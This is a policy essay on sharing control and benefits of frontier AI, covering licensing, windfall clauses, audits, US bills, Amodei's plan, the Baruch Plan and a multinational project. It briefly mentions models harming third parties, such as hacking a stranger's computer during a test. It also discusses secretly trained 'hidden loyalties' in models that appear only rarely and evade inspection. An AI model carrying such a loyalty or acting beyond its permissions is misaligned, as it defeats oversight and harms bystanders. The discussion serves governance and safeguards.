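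China has offered to help poorer countries with this. At a September 2026 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, President Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI zone for members. AIthropology Lab's *Open does not mean shared* (2026) notes that the summit's joint declaration did not adopt the zone, and that members would still need chips, training and technical standards from others.

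### Compulsory licences

A patented invention is already public, so a government that wants more companies to make a patented drug only has to lift the legal ban on copying. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property allows this through a compulsory licence, which lets others make the product without the owner's consent. The government must normally try to negotiate first, and the owner must receive adequate payment. Brazil issued such a licence in 2007 for the HIV drug efavirenz. The American company Merck had offered to cut its price from $1.59 a pill to $1.10, but Brazil imported Indian copies for about 45 cents each and paid Merck a royalty of 1.5 per cent.

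The same method would work poorly for secret weights, because outsiders mainly lack the file, not permission to use it. A government would have to order the developer to hand the weights over. In the United States it would probably also have to pay their full value, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that a trade secret can be property that the government must pay for if it takes it. Each company that received the file would be another target for thieves. And if the government later changed its mind, it could not recall every copy of the weights the way it could close a drug factory.

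Timing is another difficulty. Brazil spent years bargaining with Merck over a drug that stayed useful throughout, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within a year. A regulator could act faster by ordering the developer to sell online access at a fixed price, which is close to Cotra's rule.

### A promise about future profits

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. They defined such profits relative to the output of the world economy, and the share given away would rise with profits, as income tax rates rise with income.

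Here is how one such schedule could work if the world produces $120 trillion a year.

| Part of the company's yearly profit | Share it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion (0.1% of world output) | Nothing |
| From there to $1.2 trillion (1%) | 1% |
| From there to $12 trillion (10%) | 20% |
| Anything above that | 50% |

A company that earned $2.4 trillion would give away about $250 billion, or roughly $30 for every person on Earth. That would be far more than all governments now spend on foreign aid, but it would not replace the translator's lost income unless most of it went to people like her.

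Only the company has to agree, and agreeing costs it almost nothing today, because no company's profits come near the higher brackets. A promise might also please employees and the public. But the company would have to pay only once it had become enormously rich, and perhaps powerful enough to ignore a court. It could also keep its official profit low by spending everything on more data centres.

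OpenAI changed such a promise before it had to pay anything out. In 2019 the company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in and promised the rest to the non-profit that controlled it. It dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025, and the non-profit received about 26 per cent of the company instead. That stake was worth roughly $130 billion, but the non-profit no longer has a claim to all returns above a limit. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their own wealth. Neither arrangement obliges a company to pay out a set share of its profits, and the non-profit and the founders choose who benefits.

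### Obeying the law instead of the owner

Cotra's other proposal is to require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them differently. Such a model would refuse if a chief executive told it to hack a regulator or plant a hidden loyalty in the next model.

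Inspectors would find it hard to detect a hidden loyalty by talking to an AI model, because the loyalty might show only in rare circumstances. They would do better to check how people change the model. A company could require several employees to approve each training run, much as a bank requires two signatures on a large payment, and keep records that no executive can delete.

The proposal offers less protection against governments. A president who controls the legislature can change the law, and the models would then follow the new law. Countries' laws also conflict, so someone would have to decide which country's law a model follows when a British hospital uses an American system.

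### Who checks the company?

Almost every plan for sharing control depends on outside auditors. Financial auditing shows what can go wrong when a company picks and pays its own auditor. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and failed to stop the fraud that destroyed Enron the next year. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditing firms.

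Another problem is that nobody has settled what AI auditors should measure. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, replied that the blueprint's most important requirements, including outside audits and tests for severe risks, relied on methods that do not yet exist. Auditors can still find useful evidence without an agreed method, as METR did at Anthropic, but Anthropic decided how much of it the public could see.

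California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on AI companies' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It can fine them up to $1 million for a violation, a small sum for a company spending tens of billions on compute. These laws give outsiders information but leave decisions about training and release with the companies.

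### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
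| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards and possible limits on how fast AI improves |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the government limit the growth of a model's capabilities, or the resources used to develop it, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as breaking into a stranger's computer during a test.

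None of the three would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. In July the first version of the FRONTIER Act still aimed at uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte no longer formally supports Trahan's revised version.

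Congress has to act for any of this to matter, and it has been slow. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. If it passed, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, six times the three-month lead in the example of companies A and B.

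The bills would also strengthen the department that shut foreigners out of two Anthropic models in June. An official who can block a dangerous model might also delay one whose maker has annoyed the president. Control is shared if the official must publish reasons and a court can overrule the decision; otherwise, much of it moves from the company to the executive branch.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

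In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside AI companies, limit AI that improves itself without human direction, and slow development at the frontier. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

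The wait would give governments and inspectors time, but would not by itself shrink the leader's lead. If A had to wait from January to April, and B reached the same stage in April, B would have to wait until July, so A would still be three months ahead.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the plan was received coolly outside Anthropic. According to Axios (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has turned the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Sacks had told CBS News (2026), in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". From the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also warned against letting Anthropic and OpenAI decide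 the solution, but he thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation.

The worry about regulatory capture is reasonable because safety rules have fixed costs. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. Anthropic has already let in outside evaluators, so a law requiring them would mostly add to its rivals' costs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn accusations of regulatory capture before.

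But the size of the problem depends on whom the rules cover. The July version of the FRONTIER Act placed heavier duties on larger developers, which would spare most start-ups. Limits on the fastest progress would also restrict the leading company most, and Anthropic had the top-ranked public model in November. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a good reason for Congress not to let him draft the law, but it doesn't show that the law would be bad.

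### Promises to Washington and Manchester

The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

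The accord took effect faster than any of the bills could. It covers most of the leading American developers, but a company that ignores it breaks no law. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other campaign groups had told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits and safety standards set by the government.

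On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an agreement among governments called the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the African Union, so it represents many more people than the G7. But it works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding, so the United States or China could block the compact, or sign it without changing their behaviour.

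### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed sharing control of atomic technology. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, called for an international authority under the United Nations to own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Countries would still have been able to use atomic energy peacefully under licence from the authority.

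Baruch built on an earlier American report, which explained why inspection alone would not be enough. If countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out whether each one was secretly serving a bomb programme. But if only the authority could run such plants, finding any other plant would itself be a warning.

Baruch added that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and controls set up afterwards, and it refused to give up its veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further in practice because it could not work without Soviet consent.

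The order of the steps was probably the hardest problem. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. If the United States later broke its promise to give up its bombs, its scientists would still know how to make them. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he may have been unwilling to accept any plan that stopped it.

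An American offer to share control of AI would face the same suspicion if China had to stop first. Secret AI development would also be harder to detect than secret uranium enrichment, because a large data centre may have an ordinary use, such as running an online shop, while a secret uranium plant has few innocent explanations.

### A project owned by many countries

Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government by default. If that is a real possibility, it thinks a group of democratic governments should run the project, because if one member turned authoritarian, the others would oppose it. It holds these views weakly, and says only that the scenario makes such a design more attractive than it would otherwise be.

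Forethought would exclude undemocratic governments from control. It doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a worldwide democracy. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join, the figure was 31 per cent.

Each member would have a fixed number of votes, weighted roughly by population. Giving every country one vote would give a state of three million people over 100 times as much power per person as the United States. If votes were instead allotted one per person, a country might use advanced technology to increase its population rapidly, perhaps by creating digital citizens, and take over. Forethought admits that fixed votes could become very unfair as populations changed.

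Members would also have to renegotiate the arrangement after a set period. Forethought bases the arrangement on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began in 1964 under interim rules. The United States held a majority of the votes at first and gave it up in the permanent agreement that followed. Countries outside the AI project would receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project would not violate their sovereignty.

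One objection to a coalition is that it would create the concentration of power it is meant to prevent, and Forethought's own analysis supports this. A coalition would have more military force than a single country and might include the whole chip supply chain, so outsiders would have less power to restrain it. For example, the Dutch could not threaten to withhold chip-making machines if they were members. Intelsat is a limited precedent, because satellites never gave its members the power to ignore everyone else. If an AI project gave its members a decisive advantage, they could vote to extend their own term.

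Supporters of a joint project reply that, without it, a single government or company may gain a decisive lead. In that case a coalition is safer, because several governments would have to agree before anyone misused the lead. But if the leading developers would otherwise stay close together, merging them would remove an existing check. The case for the project therefore depends on how likely a decisive lead is without it.

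Outsiders also need a reason to trust the coalition's assurances. If nobody can challenge the coalition, its promise of money and independence is as hard to enforce as a windfall clause. The promise would be more credible if outsiders received something they could keep, such as chips on their own land, before the project got too far ahead of them.

### What is law so far

As of early December 2026, the laws specifically about sharing control of frontier AI mainly require disclosure, and the more ambitious ideas are still proposals.

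| | Law | Promise or voluntary practice | Only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use** | Compulsory licences for patents; planning for CalCompute | Publication of open weights | Cotra's sales rule; compulsory licences for weights; the BRICS open-source zone |
| **Benefits** | Ordinary taxes | The founders' pledges at Anthropic | The windfall clause |
| **Control** | Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois | The White House accord; evaluators inside Anthropic | A duty to train models to obey the law; the three bills; Amodei's plan; the Manchester Compact; Forethought's project |
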